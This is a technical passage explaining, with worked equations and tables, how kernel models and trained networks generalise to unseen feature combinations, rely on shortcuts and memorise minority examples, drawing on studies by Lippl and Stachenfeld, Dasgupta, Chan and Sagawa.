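The coefficients also show why the model answers correctly. If an exemplar learner gave every example equal weight, its coefficients would be 1, −1 and −1. The green diamond and the purple circle would then contribute S and −S to the output for the green circle, which would cancel to zero. Fitting the training data exactly breaks this tie. The purple diamond lowers the output for the green diamond, because they share a shape and have opposite labels, so the green diamond needs a larger coefficient to reach its target. The purple diamond also lowers the output for the purple circle, but these two have the same label, so the purple circle needs a coefficient of smaller magnitude. At S = 0.4 the two coefficients are 1.59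 and −0.41, so the green diamond's contribution clearly outweighs the purple circle's and the model answers "dax".

### Where the weight goes at a salience of 0.4

We can use the list of features to see what the readout has learned. At S = 0.4, the features for green, purple, diamond and circle each have strength 0.4, and each conjunction has strength 0.2. The amount a feature adds to the squared norm is its squared contribution to an output divided by its strength. The table compares the minimum-norm solution with the smallest solution that ignores shape and the smallest that ignores colour.

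| | Colour and memorising only | Minimum-norm solution | Shape and memorising only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.667 | 0.635 | none |
| Purple | −0.8 | −0.753 | none |
| Diamond | none | 0.047 | 0 |
| Circle | none | −0.165 | −0.667 |
| "Green and diamond" | 0.333 | 0.318 | 1 |
| "Purple and diamond" | −0.2 | −0.294 | −1 |
| "Purple and circle" | −0.2 | −0.082 | −0.333 |
| Squared norm | 3.667 | 3.471 | 11.667 |
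| Output for the green circle | 0.667 | 0.471 | −0.667 |

If the readout ignores shape, the green diamond adds 1.667 to the squared norm. The two purple objects share the purple feature and together add 2.0, for a total of 3.667. The green circle then gets an output of 0.667, as in the invariance task. The colour-only solution therefore has a memorisation leak but no shortcut bias.

Combining the shortcut with one memorised example does not give the smallest weights, because it leaves the shape features unused. Minimising the norm favours spreading weight across every feature that helps, and the circle feature can supply part of the output for the purple circle.

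The diamond feature is less obviously useful, because one diamond is a dax and the other is a fep. A positive contribution from it makes the green diamond easier to fit and the purple diamond harder. But fitting the green diamond adds more to the norm, because no other training example shares its colour, so a small positive contribution reduces the norm overall. Both shape features therefore acquire weight in the direction of the shortcut.

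In the minimum-norm solution, this changes how much the model memorises each example. The purple circle now gets part of its output from its shape, so its conjunction feature shrinks from 0.2 to 0.082. The purple diamond, which the shape rule gets wrong, has to overcome both a positive contribution from "diamond" and a slightly weaker one from "purple", so its conjunction feature grows from 0.2 to 0.294. The two examples needed equal memorisation in the colour-only solution, but the exception to the shortcut now needs more than three times as much as the other.

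The total amount of memorisation hardly changes. The conjunction features contribute 0.956 to the squared norm in the colour-only solution and 0.971 in the minimum-norm solution. The squared norm falls because the colour features' contribution drops from 2.711 to 2.426, while the shape features add only 0.073. Shape makes up about 2% of the squared norm but lowers the margin on the green circle by 0.196. Of this, 0.165 comes directly from the circle feature and 0.031 from the green feature's reduced contribution.

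The squared norm has also fallen by 0.196. For any salience S, the squared norm in both solutions is 3 plus the margin on the green circle, so using shape to reduce the squared norm reduces the margin by the same amount.

The last column of the table shows why the model does not adopt the shortcut outright. Without colour, the diamond feature is useless because it would need a positive weight for one diamond and a negative weight for the other, so the readout must fit each diamond entirely through its conjunction. These two conjunctions alone add 10 to the squared norm. A literal version of the shape rule, with contributions of +1 for diamonds and −1 for circles and one memorised exception, has an even larger squared norm of 25, because the exception needs a correction of −2 to turn +1 into −1.

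The phrase "a shortcut plus one memorised example" therefore describes a tendency of the minimum-norm solution. Lippl and Stachenfeld similarly describe it as partial reliance on the strategy. The solution blends a strong colour rule with a weak shape rule and memorises most where the two disagree. In this task the colour rule always prevails, since 2S²/(1 − 2S²) is positive for every S above zero. Context-dependent tasks with more components can reverse this result, and so can two changes to this task.

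### An intercept can reverse the answer

The partial exposure formula assumes that objects with nothing in common have zero similarity (κ₀ = 0). Real representations rarely satisfy this. For example, ReLU units never have negative outputs, so even unrelated inputs have some similarity. This shared similarity behaves like a feature that is always active, and its weight acts as an intercept, a constant added to every output. Many classifiers also have a separate intercept. Support vector machines, the standard implementation of the max-margin classifier, typically exclude it from the norm they minimise.

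In the invariance task this makes no difference, because there is one example of each category. Under partial exposure, two of the three training examples are feps. An intercept can fit part of both at once, so it becomes negative and lowers the output for the green circle. Lippl and Stachenfeld argue that the shared similarity often has negligible influence, and they prove that it has none in a family of addition tasks. They don't extend the partial exposure formula to include the shared similarity, but one can solve the same equations with an intercept.

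Add a constant b to the left side of each of the three equations. If b does not count towards the norm, minimising the norm also requires a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0. Adding the equations for the green diamond and the purple circle gives 2S·a₂ + (a₁ + a₃) + 2b = 0. Since a₁ + a₃ = −a₂, it follows that b = a₂(1 − 2S)/2. The equation for the purple diamond then gives a₂ = −2/(3 − 4S), and the output for the green circle is

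margin = (4S − 1)/(3 − 4S)

At S = 0.5 the margin is still 1, and at S = 0.4 it is 0.429 instead of 0.471. At S = 0.3 it is 0.111 instead of 0.220, or about half. The margin reaches zero at S = 0.25, and below that the model calls the green circle a fep. At S = 0.2 the margin is −0.091.

Some of this reversal is due to the unequal number of feps and daxes and would occur without any shortcut. To separate the two effects, we can repeat the calculation for a readout that has an intercept but ignores shape. The margin of this readout is (6S − 1)/(3 − 2S), which is negative only for S below 1/6. At S = 0.2, this readout is still correct, with a margin of 0.077. So when S is between 1/6 and 1/4, the wrong answer requires both the intercept and the weight on shape.

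Showing the learner the green diamond twice, to even out the labels, would not help. An exact repetition adds no new condition for the readout to satisfy, so the minimum-norm solution stays the same. This happens because all examples of a kind are identical in this task. Photographs of green diamonds would differ from one another, and each additional one would make the green feature more useful relative to memorisation.

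The size of the effect depends on the network's depth. With one hidden layer of random ReLU units, unrelated objects are about a third as similar as identical ones. Including this shared similarity, with no separate intercept, changes the partial exposure margin only from 0.57 to 0.56, which supports treating it as negligible. After eight layers, however, the shared part is 83% of the similarity between identical objects, and S is down to 0.23. The formula without the shared part then gives a margin of 0.12, but the full calculation gives −0.03. A readout trained on a deep random network can therefore get the held-out object wrong even though a simple rule fits all its training data.

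### Unequal salience, and the behaviour of trained networks

So far colour and shape have been equally salient. Dasgupta and colleagues tested networks on tasks whose components differed in salience. In one task, a small recurrent network classified IMDb film reviews. The relevant component was whether a review was positive or negative, and the irrelevant one was whether it contained the word "film", which is about equally common in both kinds. The network was trained without one of the four combinations, then tested on reviews with that combination.

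When the network had never seen the word "film" in training, it classified 84% of these reviews correctly. When it had seen the word, but only in reviews with one sentiment, accuracy fell to 30.1%. In the cue-conflict condition, where the word predicted the sentiment perfectly, accuracy was 19.7%, which shows that the network picked up the word much more readily than the sentiment.

An accuracy of 30.1% is well below chance, and the formula for equal salience cannot account for it. Lippl and Stachenfeld's definition of salience also allows components to differ, though, and the three equations are no harder to solve in that case. If the relevant component has salience r and the irrelevant one has salience s, the partial exposure margin with κ₀ = 0 is

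margin = r − s + 2rs(1 + s − r)/(1 − r² − s²)

Suppose the conjunction keeps a salience of 0.2 while the irrelevant component gains at the expense of the relevant one. The margin is 0.35 with r = 0.3 and s = 0.5, and 0.16 with r = 0.2 and s = 0.6. With r = 0.1 and s = 0.7 it is −0.15, so the model gives the wrong answer. For the same saliences, the margin is 0.33 in the zero-shot condition and −0.6 under cue conflict. The IMDb results follow this order, with accuracy well above chance in the zero-shot condition, below chance under partial exposure and lowest under cue conflict. The match is only qualitative, because the recurrent network learned its own features and the formula assumes fixed ones.

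Unequal salience makes the shortcut harmful only when the readout can also memorise the exception that the shortcut gets wrong. If the conjunction has no salience, so that r + s = 1, the readout cannot memorise the exception and has to use the relevant component in full to fit the training data. The margin is then 1, however faint the relevant component is.

Dasgupta and colleagues found a milder version of the effect in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes such as "blond" and "male". They trained residual networks, a standard type of image classifier, on six pairs of attributes. No pair showed significantly better accuracy under partial exposure than in the zero-shot condition. The drop in accuracy was larger when the irrelevant attribute was the easier one to learn, but it remained when both were equally easy, as the kernel calculation predicts, because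 the margins in the table differ even with equal salience. The depth and width of the networks made no measurable difference, whereas depth lowers S in random networks. The behaviour of trained networks therefore evidently depends on more than their initial similarities.

Blond men are rare in CelebA, so they are a naturally occurring example of a poorly covered combination. Under partial exposure, a network trained to recognise blond hair classified 49.8% of the held-out blond men correctly. When the researchers discarded all photographs of non-blond men, accuracy rose to 68.2%. For a network trained to tell men from women, discarding the blond women raised accuracy on the same group from 60.2% to 75.1%. In both cases the discarded photographs were correctly labelled and consistent with the rule the network needed to learn. They lowered accuracy because they paired the irrelevant attribute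 with only one value of the relevant one, so that the hair classifier, for example, saw men only without blond hair.

A correlation of a given strength between the two attributes can be harmless or harmful, depending on which combinations are missing from the training set. Under partial exposure, with equal numbers in the two categories, the correlation coefficient between the relevant and irrelevant components is 0.58. Dasgupta and colleagues constructed another training set with the same coefficient in which all four combinations occurred, and the drop in accuracy disappeared. This is unsurprising under the kernel model, because a quarter of the second set's examples in the relevant category have the combination that partial exposure withholds, and a model that fits its training data exactly will fit those too.

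A simpler experiment in the same paper tests the role of the conjunction directly. The inputs were points in a plane, with one coordinate relevant and the other irrelevant. A linear classifier that had only the two coordinates did equally well with and without partial exposure. Adding their product as a third feature let the classifier represent a conjunction, and partial exposure then lowered its accuracy. Penalising the squared weights reduced this drop in accuracy, and penalising their absolute values eliminated it. The effect of the absolute-value penalty fits the earlier calculation, in which the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights did not rely on memorisation.

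Other networks have shown no loss of accuracy. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave the partial exposure task to transformers. Each input consisted of two blocks of 32 random numbers, one block per component, so neither component was easier to learn. A transformer trained on the three combinations always labelled the held-out combination according to the relevant component. The researchers balanced the labels by showing one combination twice as often as the others, but the result was the same without this balancing.

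This result is compatible with the kernel formula, which also predicts a correct answer when the components are equally salient and there is no large shared similarity. Chan and colleagues recorded how often the model chose each label, so their result cannot show whether the margin had shrunk. A transformer with all its layers trained may also learn features that favour the relevant component.

The same architecture behaved differently when its weights stayed fixed and the three combinations appeared as examples in its input. After training on sequences that could be solved equally well by rules or by comparison, it chose the two candidate labels equally often. The exemplar learner with equal coefficients behaves the same way, since its output for the green circle is zero. No procedure had adjusted the coefficients to fit the three examples, so neither label was favoured.

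When Chan and colleagues trained the transformer on sequences that required a rule, it applied rules to new sequences as well, so learning from the input does not inherently lead to this indecision. They also tested language models on descriptions of coloured shapes with nonsense names. After accounting for its general preference for colour over shape, a 70-billion-parameter model relied partly on the predictive feature, while a 1-billion-parameter model behaved almost exactly like an exemplar learner.

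## Addition and context tasks, in kernel models and trained networks

In the partial exposure task, the output for the green circle came only from "green" and "circle", because no training example contained the two together. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that all kernel models with this kind of similarity pattern share this limit, however many components the inputs have. On a new combination, the model can only add up values for the components and partial combinations that occurred in training. This property, which they call conjunction-wise additivity, determines which tasks the model can solve. Even on tasks within the limit, the model can generalise badly. In an addition task only the memorisation leak occurs, while in a context-dependent task the model can rely entirely on the shortcut.

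### What a kernel model can compute on a new combination

With two components, the model's output on a training example has three parts:

f(x) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

The last part lets the model fit any training labels. On a new combination it is zero, leaving f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂). With three components, a new combination may still contain pairs that occurred in training, and the terms for those pairs keep their values.

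The proof starts from the kernel form, with a coefficient aᵢ for each training example. As in the three-object task, each similarity splits into contributions, here one (δ_J) for every set J of components on which the two inputs agree, including the empty set. Grouping the terms by J gives

f(x) = sum over J of δ_J × (sum of aᵢ over the training examples that agree with x on J)

The bracket depends on x only through its values for the components in J. If no training example has that combination of values, the bracket is empty and the term is zero. The argument holds for any labels and when some components are more salient than others.

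This rules out some simple-looking tasks. In transitive equivalence, six items belong to two hidden classes, say A, B, C and D, E, F. The learner sees some pairs labelled "same" or "different" and has to work out the rest, for instance that A and C match because both match B. Suppose the pairs (A, C), (D, F), (A, F) and (D, C) are all new. For an additive model,

f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C)

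because both sides contain the same four values. The left side should be positive (two matches) and the right side negative (two mismatches), so the model must get at least one pair wrong. It can still fit every training pair by memorising it.

A kernel model can learn to order the items, because it can give each item a rank and subtract one rank from the other. "And" and "or" are also additive, while "exclusive or" and multiplication are not. Tasks can differ in this way even when their descriptions sound similar. For example, a kernel model can learn to infer A > C from A > B and B > C, but not A = C from A = B and B = C.

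Real representations never have perfectly regular similarities. Lippl and Stachenfeld show that if the irregularities are random, individual models can depart from additivity, but their average remains additive. Such departures are noise, so they do not systematically help on a task like transitive equivalence.

### Addition: a leak without a shortcut

In the addition task, each of two components stands for a number from −4 to 4, and the target is their sum. The training set contains every pair in which at least one component has one of p chosen values. If the only chosen value is 0, the model trains on 17 of the 81 pairs, such as 3 + 0 and 0 + 4, and the test set includes 3 + 4.

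Both components matter equally and neither predicts the sum alone, so there is no shortcut to learn. The correct rule is also perfectly additive. But the minimum-norm solution underestimates every new sum by the same factor:

output = m × (correct sum), where m = pS/(1 + (p − 2)S)

S is again the salience of one component. The formula assumes that both the chosen values and the full set of values average to zero.

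To derive it, scale the similarities so that identical inputs have similarity 1 and inputs with nothing in common have similarity 0. Take a number v that is not among the chosen values, and let b be the sum of the coefficients of the p training pairs with v in first place. Fitting the pair (v, w) exactly requires

S·b + S·(sum of the coefficients of pairs with w in second place) + (1 − 2S)·a = v + w

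where a is the coefficient of that pair. Now add up these conditions for all p chosen values of w. The w's on the right cancel, and so do the middle terms, because the values average zero. This leaves (pS + 1 − 2S)·b = pv. In a new pair, the first number contributes S·b, which is therefore m times v, and the second number contributes in the same way.

This is the earlier result for shared and example-specific features, s/(s + c/k), with s = S, c = 1 − 2S and k = p. The p training pairs that contain a 3 share one weight on "3", but each also has its own conjunction feature. At S = 0.4:

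| Number of chosen values, p | Training pairs | Slope m | Output for 3 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.667 | 4.67 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 56 | 0.889 | 6.22 |

The slope depends only on p and S, not on the choice of values, so the kernel model does no better when test sums lie inside the training range (interpolation) than when they lie outside it (extrapolation). Testing only whether a sum is positive would also not reveal the leak, because multiplying by m never changes the sign.

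### Context dependence: when the shortcut wins

The second task has three components: a context with two values, and two features with six values each. Three values of each feature indicate category 1 and three indicate category 2. The first feature determines the answer in context 1, and the second feature determines it in context 2.

In every held-out input, feature 1 indicates category 2 and feature 2 indicates category 1, so the correct answer is category 2 in context 1 and category 1 in context 2. Removing these inputs from training leaves more category 1 than category 2 examples in context 1, and the reverse in context 2. The rule "context 1 means category 1, context 2 means category 2" therefore does better than chance on the training set but is wrong on every held-out input.

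Lippl and Stachenfeld use three versions of the task, which differ in how many values of each feature appear in the held-out combinations. The full set has 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 inputs, and the context rule is right on 36 of them.

| Version | Held-out inputs | Training inputs | Context rule right in training | Context rule right on held-out inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD-1 | 2 | 70 | 36 (51%) | 0 |
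| CD-2 | 8 | 64 | 36 (9/16, or 56%) | 0 |
| CD-3 | 18 | 54 | 36 (2/3) | 0 |

A kernel model could solve all three. The held-out inputs contain new pairs of features, but every pair of a context and a feature value has occurred in training, and those pairs are enough to determine the answer. The model can assign the right answer to each pair of context 1 and a value of feature 1, do the same for context 2 and feature 2, and assign zero to everything else.

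A small change to the design makes the task unsolvable for an additive model. Suppose two cues both mean "use feature 1", and some feature values appear in training with only one of them. A learner that treated the cues as equivalent could infer the missing combinations, but an additive model has no value for a pair of cue and feature that was absent from training.

Lippl and Stachenfeld found that, on each version of the original task, a kernel model answered either all held-out inputs correctly or none of them. This happens because the training set is symmetric. Swapping two feature values that play the same role leaves it unchanged, and so does swapping the two contexts along with their features and categories. These swaps can turn any held-out input into any other, so all held-out inputs have the same margin, and accuracy is 0% if that margin is negative.

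To calculate the margin for CD-3, we describe the representation with three saliences: S(1;3) for each single component, S(2;3) for each pair and S(3;3) for the conjunction of all three. There are three single components, three pairs and one full conjunction, so 3S(1;3) + 3S(2;3) + S(3;3) = 1. For a held-out input in context 1, the individual contributions of the two features cancel in the representations below. That leaves the context, which pushes the output towards category 1 (wrong), and the pair of context and feature 1, which pushes it towards category 2 (right). The context has an advantage because each context appears in 27 training examples, while this pair appears in only three.

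The table gives rounded results for a max-margin readout from very wide random networks whose input has one unit per value. A squared ReLU unit outputs the square of a ReLU unit's output.

| Units | Hidden layers | S(1;3) | S(2;3) | S(3;3) | Push from the context (wrong) | Push from the pair (right) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0.271 | 0.056 | 0.020 | 0.72 | 0.16 | −0.56 |
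| ReLU | 3 | 0.203 | 0.094 | 0.107 | 0.47 | 0.26 | −0.22 |
| Squared ReLU | 1 | 0.217 | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.22 |
| Squared ReLU | 3 | 0.101 | 0.139 | 0.280 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

All four readouts fit the training set perfectly, but the first three get every held-out input wrong and the last gets every one right. The readout always follows the shortcut when S(2;3) is below about 0.69 times S(1;3). It follows the correct rule when S(2;3) is above about 0.81 times S(1;3), as long as S(3;3) is no more than six times S(2;3). This agrees with Lippl and Stachenfeld's finding that a kernel model solves CD-3 only if pairs are salient enough relative to single components. In CD-2 and CD-1, the context is a much weaker predictor, and only representations with very low S(2;3) fail.

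Depth therefore has a more complicated effect here than in the addition task, where it only worsens the leak. In a random network, S(1;3) falls with each layer and S(3;3) rises, while S(2;3) rises and then falls. Some depth can help by making pairs more salient, but in the limit of infinite depth, a ReLU network represents only the full conjunction. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this sensitivity to architecture could explain why earlier studies disagree about whether separating the components of an input helps a model generalise.

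Squared loss and the max-margin classifier gave the same result in the three-object task, but here they can give opposite results. In 18 of the 54 training examples, the context and both features all point to the correct category. With one ReLU layer, the max-margin readout gives these examples margins of 2.5. Squared loss lowers these margins to 1, which reduces the weight on the context. As a result, the margin on the held-out inputs is 0.80 with squared loss, compared with −0.56 for the max-margin readout on the same representation.

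This follows from additivity. If the model memorises little, its output for a held-out input in context 1 is close to its output for an easy example, minus 1 for a training example on which the two features disagree, and minus another 1 for a training example on which both features indicate category 2. An easy margin of 1 therefore gives about −1, which is correct, but a margin of 2.5 gives about 0.5, which is wrong.

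The full conjunction then fits whatever the other features do not. Lippl and Stachenfeld measured the weights of two three-layer networks with different units. The network that failed CD-3 had put much more weight on both the context and the full conjunction than the other network had. They describe the failing network as using the context shortcut and memorising the remaining training data.

### Image networks trained from scratch

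Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained all layers of image networks on the same tasks. They built each input from several images, one per component. In the MNIST version, each value corresponded to a digit class, so the value 3 might be represented by any image of a handwritten seven. They stacked the images as separate channels, either aligned or shifted apart by a number of pixels. They randomly reassigned the classes to values in each of ten repetitions to prevent similarities between particular classes from affecting the results.

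Convolutional networks (ConvNets) learned the MNIST versions, with 20,000 training samples for addition and 30,000 for context dependence. Residual networks and vision transformers learned equivalent tasks built from CIFAR-10 photographs, with 40,000 samples for each task.

To test for additivity, the researchers averaged a network's outputs over all images of the same combination, then used a linear regression to predict these averages from the components and conjunctions that had occurred in training. The regression predicted test outputs very well. In the ConvNets trained on context dependence, it generally explained more than 95% of the variance, though less when the digits were close together. A deep network could in principle compute something different on new combinations, so this result was not guaranteed.

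On addition, the average outputs for new combinations lay close to a straight line when plotted against the correct sums, with a slope below 1, which is the compression the kernel formula predicts. The pattern was clearest in the ConvNets and slightly noisier in the other two architectures.

Shifting the images apart should change the salience, because a ConvNet's early filters each cover a small patch and two digits in the same place activate them jointly. In an intermediate layer, S(1;2) was indeed lower for closer digits. The slope on new combinations increased with distance, as the formula predicts, although only slightly in the vision transformers. Distance had no systematic effect on the ConvNets' accuracy for familiar combinations, so the closer digits were not just harder to read. Slopes also rose with the number of chosen values, and adding fully connected layers to the ConvNets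 made generalisation worse.

On context dependence, all three architectures scored above chance on CD-1 and CD-2 and below chance on CD-3. A network that had failed to learn the task would score about 50%, so these networks had learned a rule that gave wrong answers on the held-out inputs. The regression on the ConvNets' outputs showed a large weight on the context. When the digits were close together, the ConvNets did worse on CD-1 and CD-2, but their accuracy on CD-3 rose to about chance as the weight on the context shrank.

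### Where the predictions fail

The theory predicts the direction of these effects better than their size. It assumes a fixed representation, but the ConvNets' representations changed during training on addition. The researchers calculated S(1;2) from the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a network responds to small changes in all its weights, and it shifted substantially. Networks with a higher initial S(1;2) generally had steeper slopes, but the points did not follow the formula's curve. The residual networks and vision transformers did not fit their training data perfectly, so the leak may not account for all of their compression.

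The prediction that interpolation is no easier than extrapolation held in the ConvNet experiments, except with four chosen values, where the slope was lower for extrapolation. Fully connected ReLU networks deviated further from this prediction. Trained on the chosen values −4 and 4, they generalised perfectly, although the kernel formula gives a slope below 1. With −2 and 2, they generalised perfectly to numbers inside that range but not outside it. With 0 alone, their outputs were compressed, as in the kernel model.

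In a harder test, Lippl and Stachenfeld trained readouts on the representations of 1,800 existing models. These models had been trained on DSprites, a dataset of simple shapes that vary in properties such as position and size, and were designed to represent each property separately. For addition, the two components were horizontal and vertical position. On average over 50 random versions of each task, the readouts were still roughly additive, and none of the models could systematically solve transitive equivalence. But S(1;2) did not predict the error on addition at all.

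The likely reason is that nearby positions have similar representations, so similarity depends on more than the number of shared components. The pattern that the theory assumes accounted for only 10% to 50% of the variation in similarity. The additivity result therefore still holds in less regular representations, but the formula for the slope does not.

The researchers also trained the DSprites models on a smaller context task, with four values per feature. Most models scored below chance when the whole critical block was held out and above chance when a single pair of feature values was held out, though accuracy was generally low. With the block removed, the context rule gives the correct answer for 16 of the 24 remaining inputs, or two thirds, as in CD-3. The shortcut may therefore explain these failures too, although the models barely represented shape, which served as the context.

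### What feature learning changes

Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer from extremely small initial weights, so that their features changed a great deal during training. These networks solved CD-1 and CD-2 but failed CD-3. Their outputs were perfectly additive, and the failure again came from relying on the context. Learning new features doesn't remove this shortcut, because the context is already easily available and predicts two thirds of the training labels.

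On transitive equivalence, by contrast, kernel-regime networks failed, as the theorem requires, but feature-learning networks generalised correctly. The preference for a few strong hidden units, described earlier, helps explain this result. A unit that responds to the pair (A, B) can also respond to (B, C) if it has the same incoming weights for A, B and C. Sharing the unit keeps the total size of the weights down, and the shared unit also responds to (A, C), a pair that never appeared in training. The trained units did have identical weights for equivalent items.

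ConvNets generalised to new pairs only under favourable conditions. On an MNIST version of the task with 20,000 samples, they didn't generalise at all when the two digits overlapped, but improved as the digits moved apart.

Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, independently reached a similar conclusion. They trained two-layer networks to judge whether two random vectors were identical, then tested them on vectors not seen in training. A single parameter controlled how much the hidden features changed. Networks whose features changed a lot learned the task from a few distinct vectors, whatever the vectors' length. Networks close to the kernel regime needed many more, and the theory predicts that this number grows at most with the square of the length. These networks could eventually succeed, unlike the kernel models on transitive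 equivalence, because real-valued vectors can resemble one another in ways that arbitrary symbols cannot.

### Related experiments by other groups

Several later studies tested networks on new combinations but didn't measure the slope or the salience, so they provide only indirect evidence about the theory. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 image models on six datasets and varied how many components a test image shared with its closest training image. In most cases, accuracy rose with that number even though the training set stayed the same size. An additive model should show this pattern, because more overlap gives it more familiar pairs and triples to add up. But a model that compared test images with similar training images might show it too, so the result doesn't distinguish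 between the two explanations.

The addition formula also implies that extra partners for each value should help, while repeats of the same combinations should not. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found this pattern in residual networks trained to name two properties of an image. Accuracy on new combinations improved with more values and more combinations, but not with more images of the same combinations. With high diversity, the networks also learned additive representations, in which each property contributed its own vector to a sum. The kernel theory cannot explain this effect of diversity because it holds the representation fixed. Uselis et al. also prove that two combinations per value are enough for perfect generalisation when the representation is additive.

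The same group later asked, in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), what a representation must look like for a readout to generalise reliably. Their analysis starts from the max-margin solution, as the calculation for CD-3 does. They require the readout to classify every combination correctly and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set it learned from. For properties with two values, they prove that the representation must then be a sum of one vector per property, with changes in different properties at right angles to each other. Such a representation has no conjunction features, which corresponds to S = 0.5 in the two-component tasks.

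Large pretrained image models meet this condition only partly. In models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, such sums explained 40% to 60% of the variation in the relevant part of the representation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Models with higher values were also more accurate on unseen combinations. The models differ in many other ways, but this correlation is in the direction that the kernel theory predicts.

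The theory assumes inputs with a fixed number of components, so it applies less directly to sequences. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions, such as sorting a string and then removing its consonants. Accuracy on new sequences fell steadily as the functions' positions and pairings differed more between training and test. Transformers trained only on final outputs did well mainly when a new sequence computed the same overall function as one from training, and their accuracy dropped to near zero without such overlaps. A model can therefore score well on an ordinary test of "unseen" sequences without having learned to combine the functions.

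The kernel approach may be more accurate when training starts from a pretrained model, because finetuning can leave the representation largely unchanged. Cheng and Lippl report that a related kernel theory, for orderings with exceptions, accurately described how pretrained models behaved during finetuning. They add that finetuning can involve biases that no kernel model captures.

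## Minority examples in overparameterised classifiers

In the tasks so far, the correct rule had no noise in it. In photographs, a bird may be blurred, half hidden or of a confusing species, while the water behind it is obvious. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) argue that this difference in noise can give the background rule the smallest weights, because a classifier that relies on the bird has to memorise examples in every group, while one that relies on the background has to memorise only the minority. Their argument concerns classifiers trained with extra weight on the minority groups, and some later results that seem to contradict it come from training without that weighting.

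### What each rule adds to the norm

In their linear model, each example has a label y and a spurious attribute a, both +1 or −1, and the input has three parts:

- a core feature, equal to y plus normal noise with variance σ_core²
- a spurious feature, equal to a plus normal noise with variance σ_spu²
- N noise features, which form a random vector with a squared length of about σ_noise²

When N is large, a linear readout can separate any training set, so training leads to the max-margin classifier. This is the readout with the smallest squared norm among those whose training margins are all at least 1.

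Weight along an example's noise vector affects almost only that example, and raising its margin by q in this way adds q²/σ_noise² to the squared norm. If the core and spurious features by themselves give example i a margin of mᵢ, the smallest possible squared norm is therefore about

w_core² + w_spu² + (1/σ_noise²) × sum over i of max(0, 1 − mᵢ)²

The sum measures memorisation. Each example adds the square of its margin's shortfall from 1, so an example that already has a margin of 1 adds nothing.

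If a readout ignores the core feature and the spurious feature has almost no noise, setting w_spu = 1 gives every majority example a margin of 1, so none needs memorising. Every minority example has a margin of −1, and memorisation must make up the shortfall of 2. The squared norm is then 1 + 4n_min/σ_noise², where n_min is the number of minority examples. Sagawa and colleagues allow for some noise by setting w_spu to about 1.31, which gives roughly 1.7 + 6.8n_min/σ_noise². In both versions, only minority examples increase the norm.

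A readout can instead ignore the spurious feature. If σ_core is 1, the core feature has the wrong sign for 16% of the examples in every group, and a positive weight on it increases their shortfall. Many other examples have the right sign but a margin below 1. Even with the best w_core, the squared shortfall averages 0.46 per example, so the squared norm is about 0.46n/σ_noise² for n training examples. Sagawa and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form, proportional to n, for every readout that separates the data without the spurious feature.

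In a large training set, the background rule therefore has the smaller norm whenever 4n_min is less than 0.46n, which means the minority is less than about 12% of the data. With a 5% minority, the sum for the background rule is 0.20n, compared with 0.46n for the alternative.

Most separators use both features, so the proof has to cover them too. The max-margin classifier's norm cannot exceed that of the background rule, and a classifier with so small a norm can memorise at most one in 200 majority examples. The proof shows that a classifier with a low worst-group error would have to put little weight on the spurious feature, and would therefore have to memorise many more majority examples than that.

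### Theorem 1 and its conditions

The resulting theorem states that the max-margin classifier has, with high probability, a worst-group error of at least 2/3 under these conditions:

- at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example
- σ_core² of at least 1
- σ_spu² of at most 1/(16 ln(100n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples
- σ_noise² of at most n_maj/360,000
- at least 100 minority examples
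- a sufficiently large number of noise features, N

For comparison, the theorem also covers a classifier without noise features that minimises a reweighted loss, in which all four groups count equally. With σ_core² = 1, σ_spu² = 0, the same ratio of majority to minority examples and unlimited data, its worst-group error is below 1/4. When the groups count equally, the spurious feature matches the label half the time, so the best weight for it is zero. The classifier then misclassifies only the 16% of examples whose core feature has the wrong sign.

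These conditions require more than 200,000 training examples. Waterbirds has far fewer examples and a much larger minority share, so the theorem does not cover it. To see which conditions matter, we can minimise the formula for the squared norm directly. The table shows the results for a noiseless spurious feature and a training set so large that only the memorisation term counts.

| Minority share of the training set | Worst-group error, σ_core = 1 | Worst-group error, σ_core = 0.5 |
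|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 2% |
| 20% | 39% | 5% |
| 10% | 58% | 7% |
| 5% | 79% | 10% |
| 1% | over 99% | 21% |
| 0.05% (the theorem's limit) | 100% | 55% |

The theorem assumes extreme imbalance mostly to simplify the proof. With σ_core = 1, the error already exceeds 2/3 when the minority is a hundred times larger than the theorem allows. The condition on core noise matters far more. Halving σ_core cuts the error at a 5% minority from 79% to 10%, and keeps it below 2/3 even when the minority is reduced to the largest size the theorem allows.

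Simulations by Sagawa and colleagues support this reading. They used 3,000 examples, a 10% minority and noise levels equivalent to σ_core = 1 and σ_spu = 0.1. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, and the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%, close to the 58% in the table. Larger models did better than smaller ones when the groups were equal in size, and also when the signal was removed from the spurious feature.

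The limit on σ_spu² keeps the spurious feature within 0.2 of +1 or −1 on every training example, so the model does not have to memorise the majority examples. With 200,000 examples, the standard deviation can be at most 0.06. In the simulations, the spurious feature could be noisier than this, and large models began to do worse than small ones roughly when it became as informative as the core feature.

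The limit on σ_noise² ensures that memorising an example adds substantially to the weight norm. If the noise vectors were extremely long, memorising would add almost nothing to the norm, and the classifier would give every example nearly the same coefficient. The spurious weight would then be slightly smaller than the core weight, at about 1 minus twice the minority share times its size. With σ_core = 1 and a 5% minority, the worst-group error would be 46%, so the lower bound of 2/3 would not hold, although the classifier would still be close to guessing on the minority.

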